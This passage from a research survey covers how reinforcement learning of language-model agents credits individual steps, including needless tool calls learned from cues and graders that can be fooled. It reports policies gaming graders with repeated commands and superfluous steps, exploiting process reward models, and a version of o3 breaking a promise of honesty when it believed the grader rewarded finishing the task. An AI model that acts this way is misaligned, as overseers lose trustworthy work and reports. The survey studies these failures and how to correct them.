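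The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards, because this agent had also learned from example runs written by GPT-5. An agent that only imitated those runs scored 45.5 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, compared with 67.2 after reinforcement learning. Removing the reward for supported answers made training unstable and often led to collapse. The rewards therefore probably helped, but without knowing how often the agent ignored evidence before and after training, we can't tell how much of the gain came from using search results better.

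### Needless searches learned from correct answers

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created the problem deliberately, which gives much better evidence of its cause. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where running Python code is more useful. In each of three runs, they added one irrelevant cue to every factual question but to none of the mathematics problems. The reward depended only on the final answer.

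They then gave the agent mathematics problems with and without the cue. The table shows how often it searched, in percent.

| Cue used in training | Advanced problems, without cue | Advanced problems, with cue | Grade-school problems, without cue | Grade-school problems, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A label that imitates a web index | 2.7 | 22.6 | 0.9 | 40.1 |
| A tag that reads "REFERENCE" | 1.8 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 21.3 |
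| An instruction to put the answer in tags | 1.7 | 23.4 | 0.0 | 9.5 |

The largest increase in searches was 39.2 percentage points. The cue must have caused it, because the problems were otherwise the same. The agents learned this association in training, since the cues raised searches by at most 1.8 points in agents trained without them.

A test that checks only final answers could easily miss needless searches. With the web-index label, the agent searched on about 40% of grade-school problems, yet its accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 84.4% without the label. The instruction about answer tags lowered accuracy much more, from 93.4% to 81.6%, but needless searches can hardly explain the whole drop because the search rate was only 9.5%.

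No grader scored the agent's steps in these runs, so spurious step credit did not cause the needless searches. A likelier explanation is that, on factual questions, attempts with a search earned more reward than attempts without one. Training would then have made the agent more likely to search when it read such a question, including the cue, and it carried that association over to mathematics. A developer who finds needless calls in a trained agent can't assume that a PRM or model judge caused them.

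Yang and colleagues also tried cues that suggest code, such as the header of a Python notebook, on the mathematics problems. These cues did not teach the agent to run needless Python code on factual questions. The largest increase on the factual test set that matched the training questions was 5.2 points, hardly more than the 4.1 points for an agent trained without cues. They attribute this to the agent's failure to get better at using Python to solve problems. Its accuracy on mathematics stayed at 45% to 50% during training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% as it learned to search effectively.

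Swapping the cues suggests that their meaning also matters. When the factual questions had the cues that suggest code, needless searches on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 points. When the mathematics problems had the cues that suggest search, needless use of Python hardly changed. The effect seems to require both a tool that the agent has learned to use well and a cue that suggests that tool.

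Yang and colleagues warn that agents may become more susceptible as they become more capable. But their experiment has only two tools, and the one the agent mastered was also the one whose use training had rewarded, so either the skill or the reward could explain the susceptibility. An agent that was already expert with a tool before training would be susceptible if skill is the cause, but fairly safe if reward is, because training would do little to increase its use of the tool. The covariance equation of Soubki and colleagues fits the reward explanation better, since it depends on which outputs gain probability and not on how skilled the policy is.

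The cue also had to be a reliable sign of a factual question. When the cue was the instruction about answer tags, needless searches on advanced problems rose by 21.7 points if it always accompanied a factual question, and by about 12 points if it did so 80% or 90% of the time. At 50% to 70%, the increase was at most 2.1 points. Each figure comes from a single run, so the apparent threshold between 70% and 80% is approximate.

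### A judge of whether each call is necessary

Penalizing tool calls that a model judge considered unnecessary almost completely removed the effect of the cues. The judge, GPT-5 Nano, read the question, the name of the tool and the agent's input to it, and decided whether the call was necessary. Each call it judged unnecessary reduced the reward by 0.5, and necessary calls did not change the reward. With this penalty, the cues raised searches on mathematics problems by at most 0.3 points. Accuracy on grade-school problems with a cue was about 92%, compared with 81.6% to 86.4% without the penalty.

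This is good evidence that a model judge can reduce unearned credit for actions as well as cause it. Several features of the design also make this judge hard to exploit. An agent can't raise its reward by adding steps, because the judge only subtracts. The judge doesn't see the agent's reasoning, which can sway judges that read it. The reward for correct answers discourages the agent from avoiding tools it needs.

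This protection is incomplete, however, because the agent writes the input that the judge reads and can add comments to its Python code claiming that the code is necessary. The judge is instructed not to rely on whether the input looks reasonable, but Yang and colleagues did not test whether a policy could learn to mislead it. They trained for only 30 updates, while some of the mathematics policies found an exploit only after hundreds.

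The judge can also discourage useful tool calls. Suppose a search raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.4 to 0.7, but the judge penalizes it as unnecessary. If searching then lowers the expected reward from 0.4 to 0.2, the agent learns not to search. The published results with the judge cover only mathematics, where searching rarely helps, so they don't show whether the agent still searches for facts it needs.

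This judge also doesn't distinguish good checks from bad ones. Its instructions define a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without the tool, and they list double-checking as unnecessary. In the leap-year run, the judge would probably penalize the first test run as well as the pointless second one. Such penalties could teach a coding agent never to test its work, which is hardly better than testing too often.

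The mathematics problems may not have needed a judge, because a fixed penalty for every search could also have stopped the agent from searching where searches don't help. Comparing the judge with a fixed penalty on factual questions, where only some searches are useful, would show how much the judge's decisions contribute.

### Repeated commands that satisfy a judge

In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) used a model judge that can also add to the reward. Their coding agent first writes a plan with stages, such as reproducing a bug, fixing it and verifying the fix. Programs, some written in the proof-checking language Lean, test some of the conditions for completing each stage, and the model judge assesses the rest. Every step in a stage gets a bonus if the agent met the conditions and a penalty if it did not.

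The researchers worried that an agent would satisfy the judge with steps that don't help complete the task. For example, if a stage requires several attempts at fixing and retesting, the agent could just run the same test several times. The judge's instructions guard against false claims ("A statement that tests passed is not evidence that they ran."), but they don't rule out these reruns, because the tests did run.

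They therefore added a penalty for single steps, which programs apply without a model judge. It covers six kinds of behaviour:

- running the same command three times in a row
- commands that do nothing, such as a pause
- commands that only print fixed text
- scripts that only print fixed text
- steps before the final one that contain no action
- rerunning a command within a stage when nothing has changed since

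The last rule would penalize step 5 of the leap-year run if both test runs belonged to the same stage. The rules would also penalize step 1, because it restates the goal without taking action. Like the judge of necessity, these rules can only lower the reward.

To test whether the penalty was needed, they trained a 9-billion-parameter agent for 30 updates with and without it. Without the penalty, the agent used commands that print fixed text and repeatedly ran commands that only read files. It repeated 66.8% more commands than before training, while the agent trained with the penalty repeated hardly any. The agent trained without the penalty also made 18.7% more tool calls and solved 49.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.0% for the agent trained with it.

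The rituals were therefore a problem in practice as well as in theory. But Wang and colleagues report only relative increases, so it's unclear what share of the agent's steps were rituals. The agent's success rate still rose from 44.0% before training, so the stage rewards did not ruin the agent the way some PRMs ruined policies in mathematics.

The experiment doesn't fully establish that the judge caused the repetition, either. Outcome rewards can also reinforce pointless steps, and the researchers don't report how often an agent trained on outcomes alone repeated commands. If that agent repeated them just as often, the judge would not be the cause. Their description of the runs does support their explanation, and so does the finding that RIVER's reward for final checks led to more checking without better results.

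The penalty's effect also varies widely. For a step in an approved stage, a flag lowers the reward from 1.5 to −1 in a successful run, but only from −0.8 to −1 in a failed run. A flag has no effect on a step in a rejected stage of a failed run, which already gets −1.2. GRPO can enlarge such small differences when every attempt at a task fails. When some attempts succeed but fewer than 75% do, the agent learns from the outcome alone, so neither the judge nor the penalties have any effect.

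In one published example, a model that judged an agent's work stage by stage approved faulty work. The agent had to write a list of text-replacement rules that turns any chess position into all the positions that could legally follow. After 40 updates, one version of the agent passed one of four tests. The judge approved four of that version's seven stages, including the one that checks whether a move leaves the king under attack. The rules in that stage did not detect attacks by knights, which caused two of the three failures. The judge had approved the stage based on a sample that did not test a knight's attack. A fault in another approved stage caused the third failure.

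Wang and colleagues nevertheless say that the stage rewards accurately identified successes and failures in this example. The share of approved stages did rise steadily, from two of eight before training to all five when the agent solved the task. The rewards followed the agent's overall progress but did not reliably locate its mistakes.

A larger check found fewer errors. Claude Fable 5.1 reviewed 5,912 stage rewards and disagreed with 4.84% of them, often because the record was too long for the judge's context window. But a policy can learn during training to produce the cases that the judge gets wrong.

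### Single habits or a general aim

The policies in these experiments could have learned separate habits, such as rerunning a test, or a general aim of pleasing whatever grades them. Rules against particular habits should work fairly well if the habits are separate, but a policy with the general aim would have a reason to look for new ways to please the grader.

A policy can replace one exploit with another without aiming to. When Cheng and colleagues penalized repetition, their policy switched to near-synonyms, but training may just have reinforced whichever variations escaped the penalty. In the *Lean4AgenticRL* experiment, the rules detected almost no rituals, but the agent may have found some that the rules miss.

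An agent's habits can also change when no grader targets them. Over five rounds of training, Kim and colleagues' agent varied in how often it used tools for verification, and it almost stopped making several tool calls at once. When they trained it on earlier runs that contained such calls, its average number of steps per task fell from 53.5 to 36.6, although the share of issues it solved also fell, from 61.5% to 59.6%. The near loss of this habit in the original training therefore added many steps for little apparent benefit.

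In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested more directly for a general aim. They define reward-seeking as how far a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that has only learned well-rewarded habits is not reward-seeking in this sense.

Their method changes a model's beliefs and measures how its behaviour responds. They fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One set of documents reports that the grader prefers a certain coding style and that users prefer the alternative, and the other set reverses these preferences. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often a model uses style $f$ when it believes that the grader prefers $f$ and the other party doesn't, the measure is

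$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive value means that the model tends to side with the grader. The preferences have to conflict because, in early experiments with documents about only one party, models inferred that other parties wanted the same thing. The researchers tested the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the users or the developer. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

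They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish the job only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference (percentage points) |
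|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version broke its promise about as often after reading documents that say the grader rewards finishing the task as it did before reading any documents. The large difference therefore comes mostly from the documents that say the grader rewards honesty. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on matters of style, while comparisons between other parties changed little. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

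These results are strong evidence that some models respond to what they believe a grader wants. They are only indirect evidence about step scores, because Højmark and colleagues studied beliefs about a grader of the model's output and did not measure needless steps. If a policy responded to a step judge in the same way, it might add routine checks once it learned that the rubric rewarded them, even before it had received a reward for one. Penalizing particular needless steps would then have less effect.

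The theoretical framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, from Apollo Research, predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. A forum post, *Physics of RL*, reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough.

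Suppose, for example, that training consists of 1,000 updates spread evenly over 100 environments, and a different habit earns reward in each. Only 10 updates reinforce each habit, while all 1,000 can reinforce a strategy that works everywhere. If this reasoning is right, using the same judge to score steps in many kinds of task could encourage a policy to learn what that judge rates highly. However, neither work tests this with step scores, and real habits often transfer between environments, which would weaken the advantage of a general strategy.

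The covariance equation is also harder to apply to a general aim than to a feature of the text, such as a repeated command. An aim is internal to the model, so the same text can reflect it more strongly after an update than before. Soubki and colleagues add a second term for this:

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + E[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Here $\Delta s$ is the change in how strongly the same output expresses the trait. They caution that this term is hard to interpret because an update may change how the model represents the trait as well as how much of it the model has. In their experiment on internal traits, they avoided this problem by freezing the part of the model where they measured the traits.

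The method of Højmark and colleagues could test whether an agent trained on step scores checks its work out of habit or to please the judge, without measuring anything inside the model. Researchers could train one agent with step scores and another on outcomes alone, then give copies of each agent opposite beliefs about whether the step judge rewards final checks. An agent that had learned only a habit of checking should check about as often under either belief, while one that had learned to please the judge should check much more often when it believes the judge rewards checks, even on tasks where checking can't reveal anything.

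## Trials of corrections to the grader and to the use of its scores

Researchers can correct spurious credit by changing what the grader responds to, as CoLD does for length and the Master-RM training does for empty answers. They can also keep the grader and limit how its mistakes affect the policy, as with the weakest-step rule, process scores for correct answers only, and rules that can only subtract reward. Either kind of correction can succeed on a fixed set of solutions and then fail when a policy trains against it. It can also work on the feature its designers targeted but miss others.

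### Adjusting features inside a PRM

In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song and colleagues try to remove the influence of stylistic features from an existing PRM without retraining it. As before, $X$ is the solution, $Y$ its label, and $Z$ shows whether the feature is present. The adjusted score is

$$E[Y \mid \text{do}(X)] = \sum_{z} E[Y \mid X, Z=z]\, P(Z=z)$$

An ordinary PRM in effect weights each term by $P(Z=z \mid X)$, the probability of the feature in this solution. The adjusted score uses the feature's overall frequency instead, so a solution no longer scores higher for containing the feature. In the routine-check example, half of all attempts included the check. A grader that relied on the check alone would now give every attempt $0.5 \times 0.76 + 0.5 \times 0.34 = 0.55$, which removes the bias but leaves the grader unable to tell attempts apart.

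The method has three stages:

1. **Extract features.** Song and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on each layer of the PRM, using 18,000 solutions. This small network rewrites the layer's activations as a long list of features, most of them inactive at any moment.
2. **Select suspects.** They label a step as reward hacking if it is mathematically wrong but scored high, and label every other step as normal. They keep the features whose average activation differs clearly between the two groups.
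3. **Adjust the score.** They set the suspect feature to a range of values, rerun the rest of the PRM for each, and average the scores according to how common each value is.

When the adjusted scores were used to guide a search with two PRMs and three policies, accuracy rose in all 12 comparisons. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on grade-school problems. The adjustment lowered the scores of reward-hacking steps by about 0.04 on average and hardly changed those of other steps. Adjusting randomly chosen features had almost no effect on either group.

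The adjustment is valid only if the suspect features include everything that influences both the writing and the labels, and carry no information about correctness. The selection method doesn't ensure this. It could select a feature that responds to the mistake itself, because it compares wrong steps that scored high with all other steps, many of them correct. Comparing high-scoring wrong steps with low-scoring wrong steps would better identify what misleads the PRM. Song and colleagues plot how strongly the chosen features activate but don't identify the text that activates them.

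The labels are also doubtful. The appendix presents two solutions as further examples of reward hacking, but both are correct as printed. One finds the distance between the foci of a hyperbola, $2\sqrt{5}$, and the other finds a polynomial coefficient, −256. The second solution does not contain the sign error that the paper describes. Doubtful labels do not invalidate the measured accuracy gains, but they make it less certain that misleading style explains those gains.

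The larger limitation for step credit is that the method counts only wrong steps as reward hacking. The second test run in the leap-year example is correct, so the method would treat it as normal no matter how much undeserved credit it received. Song and colleagues also did not train a policy against the adjusted scores, and they tested the method only on mathematics.

### Training a PRM to rank steps

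PRISM, the method in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, targets plausible errors that receive high scores. The paper attributes these high scores partly to a surplus of positive labels. In the human-labelled dataset of Lightman and colleagues, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are, because a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first mistake.

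If a step's text gives no clue either way, the best estimate of the probability that it is correct is therefore 0.73. The estimate falls below 0.5 only if the text is at least 2.7 times as typical of wrong steps as of correct ones, which is rarely true of a plausible error. On PRMBench, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM accepted about 95% of correct steps and 69% of wrong ones.

The paper argues that such false positives do more harm than false negatives. Suppose a share $p$ of attempts are correct, and a grader passes all of these and a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones. If a developer generates many attempts and keeps one that passes, the chance that it is correct approaches

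$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\alpha}$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, this is only one third, and generating more attempts can't raise it. A grader that rejects half of the correct attempts but never passes a wrong one doesn't have this limit, though it requires about twice as many attempts.

This argument applies to selection from an unlimited supply of attempts. In reinforcement learning, a false negative does direct harm because it lowers the reward for a good step, and the policy may learn to avoid that step. For example, a policy trained with the judge that penalized every check as unnecessary may learn to stop checking.

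PRISM trains the PRM on pairs of steps, one correct and one wrong, that follow the same problem and the same earlier steps. If $r^+$ and $r^-$ are their scores, the training loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the difference into the range from 0 to 1. The loss depends only on how far the correct step outscores the wrong one. This should help with confounding by difficulty, because both steps in a pair belong to the same attempt at the same task. A feature such as length could still influence the scores if correct and wrong steps differ in length.

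The labelled data yielded about 26,000 pairs. The researchers raised the total to about 220,000 by taking later steps from the same solutions and treating them as wrong next steps. For example, stating the root of a quadratic equation before simplifying the equation counts as wrong, even if the root is right. These labels reflect the order of steps rather than their effect, since a correct answer that appears early could well raise the chance of success. The method also discards pairs in which the PRM already scores the wrong step higher, although those show most clearly what it scores incorrectly.

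On PRMBench, PRISM reduced the false positive rate from 69.3% to 47.1% but raised the false negative rate from 4.3% to 12.7%. Training on the enlarged data with the usual loss reduced the false positive rate only to 67.0%, so the ranking loss seems to matter. On ProcessBench, the new PRM found more of the errors but also rejected more correct solutions. The combined score rose slightly on one of the four problem sets and fell slightly on the other three, which contradicts the paper's claim of an improvement on both benchmarks.

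PRMBench also tests features that PRISM does not target. Better ranking of correct and wrong steps did little to help with redundant steps, which are correct but useless. Their score rose from 49.1 to 53.5, while people scored 80.2. The score for circular reasoning rose from 55.0 to 66.0, and the score for errors worded with great confidence fell from 78.5 to 75.6.

### Reading the policy's activations

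*From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attention-based PRM meant to avoid relying on surface features of the text. The PRM is a small network that scores an attempt from the policy's internal activations and attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. It learned to rank correct attempts above wrong ones at the same question. Although it is called a process reward model, it gives one score to a whole attempt, so it can't distinguish a useful step from an idle one.

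To find out what the scores reflect, they had another language model, GLM-5.1, rate the reasoning in 1,200 attempts by each of two policies. They then calculated correlations separately for correct and wrong answers. Among correct answers, the score's correlation with rated quality was 0.40 for the smaller policy and 0.36 for the larger one, while its correlation with length was −0.08 and −0.03. The scores therefore separated quality from length among correct answers, but not among wrong ones, where longer attempts tended to score lower.

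The correlation with quality shows only that the scores partly agree with GLM-5.1's ratings. GLM-5.1 was given the reference answer and a note on whether the attempt was correct, and its rating of overall quality depended partly on conciseness and repetition. The two models could agree because both give tidy solutions higher scores, whether or not tidiness helps the policy. Han and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations by showing that the correlation remained, at about 0.32 to 0.33, after they controlled for the question, the correctness of the answer and the logarithm of its length. Showing that the score does not depend on length would still require lengthening attempts and scoring them again, and showing that it tracks useful reasoning would require altering that reasoning.

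Han and colleagues also trained policies with the score added to the outcome-based advantage. Across five comparisons in mathematics, the chance that at least one of eight attempts was correct rose by 2.9 percentage points on average, but average accuracy rose by only about 0.8 points. The typical response became shorter in three comparisons and longer in two, in one case by 22%. A near-zero correlation with length before training therefore did not guarantee that length would stay the same. The method also helped on programming problems that need a single answer, but they did not test it on agents.

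### Consulting the PRM only when every attempt fails

Restricting when a PRM's scores are used can matter far more than improving the PRM. *VeriGate* uses outcome rewards whenever some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail. It uses the PRM only when all attempts fail, because outcome rewards then give GRPO no training signal. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems.

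PRISM and VeriGate come from overlapping groups of researchers, and their papers list identical results for a policy trained on the original Qwen PRM. The two sets of results therefore appear comparable. The table shows the policy's accuracy in percent.

| Reward | Grade-school problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original PRM | 31.2 | 14.2 |
| PRISM | 42.5 | 15.8 |
| Original PRM, only when every attempt fails | 71.0 | 39.6 |
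| VeriGate | 72.1 | 41.6 |
| Correct answers only | 71.1 | 39.8 |

PRISM helped, but the resulting policy was still 29 points worse on grade-school problems than one trained only on correct answers. Restricting the original PRM closed almost all of the gap. VeriGate's own version, which gives separate credit to each step, did slightly better than outcome rewards on both grade-school problems and MATH-500. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, it matched outcome rewards on grade-school problems and scored 0.7 points higher on MATH-500.

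Scoring policies with an independent grader was a useful test for exploits that nobody had identified in advance. On hard problems, a policy trained on the Qwen PRM's overall scores averaged 0.51 from that PRM but only 0.03 from the Math-Shepherd PRM. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14 from the same two PRMs, respectively. Both policies solved fewer than 2% of the problems, so the first had learned to get high scores from the Qwen PRM specifically.

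VeriGate can favour longer failed attempts, because each step's credit is the sum of its own PRM score and all later ones. If every step in two failed attempts scores 0.8, the first step gets 4.0 in a five-step attempt and 8.0 in a ten-step one, so training favours the opening of the longer attempt. The PRM has no influence on problems that the policy sometimes solves, which probably keeps this bias from becoming severe, but on very hard problems nothing else limits the effect of the PRM's errors.

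### Rewards for progress

An earlier idea was to reward each step by how much it changes the value. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring this change with a separate model, the prover, which tries to finish the solution from before and after each step. A step's "progress" is the change in the prover's chance of success.

Their example of a step without progress is restating the question. A capable prover succeeds equally often before and after the restatement, so the step earns no progress reward. In arguing for progress rewards, they do not treat idle steps as mistakes, because a model may need trivial or repetitive steps to reach an answer.

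If the policy serves as its own prover, progress rewards lead to the same expected update as outcome rewards. A very strong prover succeeds after almost any step and a very weak one almost never succeeds, so neither can be used to tell good steps from bad ones. The best provers, some of which are weaker than the policy, differ from it enough to separate its steps, but roughly the same steps help both.

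Running a prover at every step takes a lot of compute, so Setlur and colleagues trained graders to predict the progress measured with it. In reinforcement learning, these graders raised accuracy by more than 6% over outcome rewards and made learning five to six times as sample-efficient. Earlier PRMs had typically improved on outcome rewards by only 1% to 2%. Setlur and colleagues attribute the gains to better exploration, so the results are not direct evidence that the graders stopped crediting idle steps. A policy could also learn to write steps whose progress the trained grader overestimates.

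### Potential-based shaping

Progress rewards can still change which policy earns the most, for example when a step helps the prover but not the policy. Potential-based shaping avoids this by making the added rewards cancel. It starts from a potential $\Phi$, which is any estimate of how promising a state is, such as a PRM's score for the solution so far. As *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains, the reward added for moving from state $s_{t-1}$ to state $s_t$ is

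$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards. As with changes in value, the terms in between cancel over a trajectory of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} F_t = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every final state must be zero. The sum is then $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every attempt at the task, so errors in the potential don't change which policy is best. This holds even if the potential changes during training.

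Here is how it works in the leap-year run with no discount and a grader that slightly overrates the idle steps.

| Step | Potential after the step | Added reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | |
| 1. Restates the goal | 0.42 | +0.02 |
| 2. Opens the file | 0.50 | +0.08 |
| 3. Corrects the condition | 0.90 | +0.40 |
| 4. Runs the test | 0.93 | +0.03 |
| 5. Runs it again | 0.95 | +0.02 |
| 6. Announces success | 0 | −0.95 |
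| Total | | −0.40 |

A run without steps 1 and 5 would also total −0.40. If the final potential were the grader's own score, for example 0.99, the total would be +0.59, and a more confident announcement could raise the total.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) also invokes the theorem, but its added rewards sum to the grader's score for the finished response. That sum differs between attempts, so the cancellation alone doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

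Other bonuses lack the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a repeated bonus for each step can favour longer trajectories, and even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which trajectory earns more. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) therefore recommends the potential form for rewards from language models, unless developers can justify a more general one.

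### A test on recorded solutions

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, applied related methods to VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions. Each line of a solution has a label of +1 if it is good and −1 if it is poor. They added up the rewards for each recorded solution and checked which solutions scored highest on each question, without training a policy.

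One of their corrections subtracts the average label of a solution from each of its labels:

$$F'_t = F_t - \bar{F}$$

The table shows the percentage of all solutions in each group. Delta is the correction from Gao and colleagues that subtracts the next step's score.

| Reward | Correct and on top | Correct but not on top | Wrong but on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome plus all labels | 7.4 | 44.8 | 3.2 |
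| Outcome plus Delta | 51.6 | 0.6 | 13.5 |
| Outcome plus labels minus their average | 52.2 | 0 | 0 |

With uncorrected labels, about 30% of the top solutions were wrong, so the reward sometimes favoured wrong solutions, which a policy might then learn to write. But the largest group of failures were correct solutions that did not rank top, and many of these may have ranked lower simply because they had fewer lines than another correct solution.

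The figure for Delta is less alarming than it looks, because most of the wrong solutions with the highest totals were probably answers to questions with no correct solution in the dataset. Delta leaves only the first line's label in the total, so a correct solution with a good first line totals 2 and a wrong one totals at most 1.

The last row's result is perfect by construction, because the adjusted labels of any solution add up to zero, so its total equals its outcome reward. Forbes and colleagues tested a second correction, which raises the totals of correct solutions until they tie and keeps the totals of wrong solutions lower. It also scored perfectly by design. Neither result shows how a policy would learn from the corrected rewards.

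### What shaping cannot repair

Shaping keeps a bad grader from changing which policy is best, but it doesn't make the grader's credit informative. If a grader labels all six steps of the leap-year run +1, subtracting the average leaves zero for every step, including the one that fixed the bug. If the run had only two steps, and the grader gave the fix 0.6 and the second test run 0.9, the adjusted rewards would be −0.15 and +0.15. These sum to zero, but the useless test run still gets a higher reward than the fix.

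In GRPO with one reward per attempt, shaping with a final potential of zero removes the PRM's influence, so the policy learns from outcomes alone. All attempts at a task start with the same potential, so shaping adds the same total to each attempt's reward, and subtracting the group's average cancels it.

Algorithms that credit each step with the rewards from that point on do keep some influence. If $R$ is the outcome reward and there is no discount, the credit for step $t$ is

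$$R + \sum_{k=t}^{T} F_k = R - \Phi(s_{t-1})$$

In the successful leap-year run, the second test run gets $1 - 0.93 = 0.07$ and the fix gets $1 - 0.50 = 0.50$, but restating the goal gets $1 - 0.40 = 0.60$, more than the fix. Only averaging over many runs, including failed ones, corrects this. The potential is a baseline, so it doesn't change the expected update. A good potential reduces the noise in training, though a bad one can increase it. The evidence about which steps help still comes from the outcomes.

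Zhang and colleagues trained policies on a reward derived from potential-based shaping. Their PRM estimates $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ makes the solution go wrong if everything before it was right. The reward for the step is

$$r_t = \log(1 - h_t)$$

The sum of these rewards is the logarithm of the estimated chance that the whole solution is right. Training stayed stable with the new reward, whereas with an ordinary PRM the reward rose while accuracy fell and the policy's solutions filled with repetition. Without access to the true answers, the policy trained with the new reward averaged 48.5% on six benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for an ordinary PRM and 42.2% for the weakest-step rule.

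This is good evidence for the reward, but the shaping theorem can't explain it. These runs had no outcome reward for the theorem to preserve, and the final potential was not zero, so the policy was directly maximizing the PRM's score for the finished solution. A likelier reason is that $r_t$ can never be positive, so extra steps can't raise the total. This also means that the fix and the second test run would both get about zero, the highest possible score, if the PRM detected no fault in either.

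The policy also used more phrases such as "let's check" as its accuracy rose. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of more meaningful reasoning, but counting phrases can't show whether the checks found anything.

### Unnamed features and agents

Correcting one exploit at a time can leave the policy able to learn another. Wang and colleagues trained models to write critiques and first rewarded a model for covering the points in human critiques. It learned to write far too many points. They switched to a measure that also penalizes superfluous points, but later in training the model began repeating identical critiques. They then instructed the grader to look for repetition.

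A more general approach constrains training without targeting any particular feature. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add a penalty that steers the policy towards flat regions, where small changes to its weights make little difference to the objective. They derive a connection between flatness and the grader's accuracy, and find in experiments that the two are correlated. In mathematics tasks with a model judge, the penalty prevented the policy from exploiting the judge. However, it doesn't improve the credit for any single step, and a policy in a flat region could still have a harmless habit such as restating the goal.

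Most of these corrections come from work on mathematics, but successors to progress rewards have also been used to train agents that search for information. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards each query for the information it adds, partly because outcome rewards can't distinguish a precise query from a redundant one. A 3-billion-parameter agent trained this way answered an average of 43.0% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks, 1.6 percentage points more than one trained with the best method that rewards only whole trajectories. The step rewards added about 6.4% to training time.

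*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) measures progress more directly. After every search, a second model answers the question from the evidence collected so far, and the reward for the search is the change in the reward for that answer. A search that finds nothing new should receive about zero, however sensible it looks, because its reward depends on the answers rather than a grader's opinion of the step.

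A search that confirms a correct answer also earns about zero. If similar searches sometimes expose a mistake and lead to a better answer, they earn a positive reward on average, so an agent could still learn to verify work it has reason to doubt. A coding agent could receive the same kind of reward if developers ran hidden tests after every step. But a first test run that exposes a bug would earn nothing, because the code doesn't change until the agent fixes the bug.
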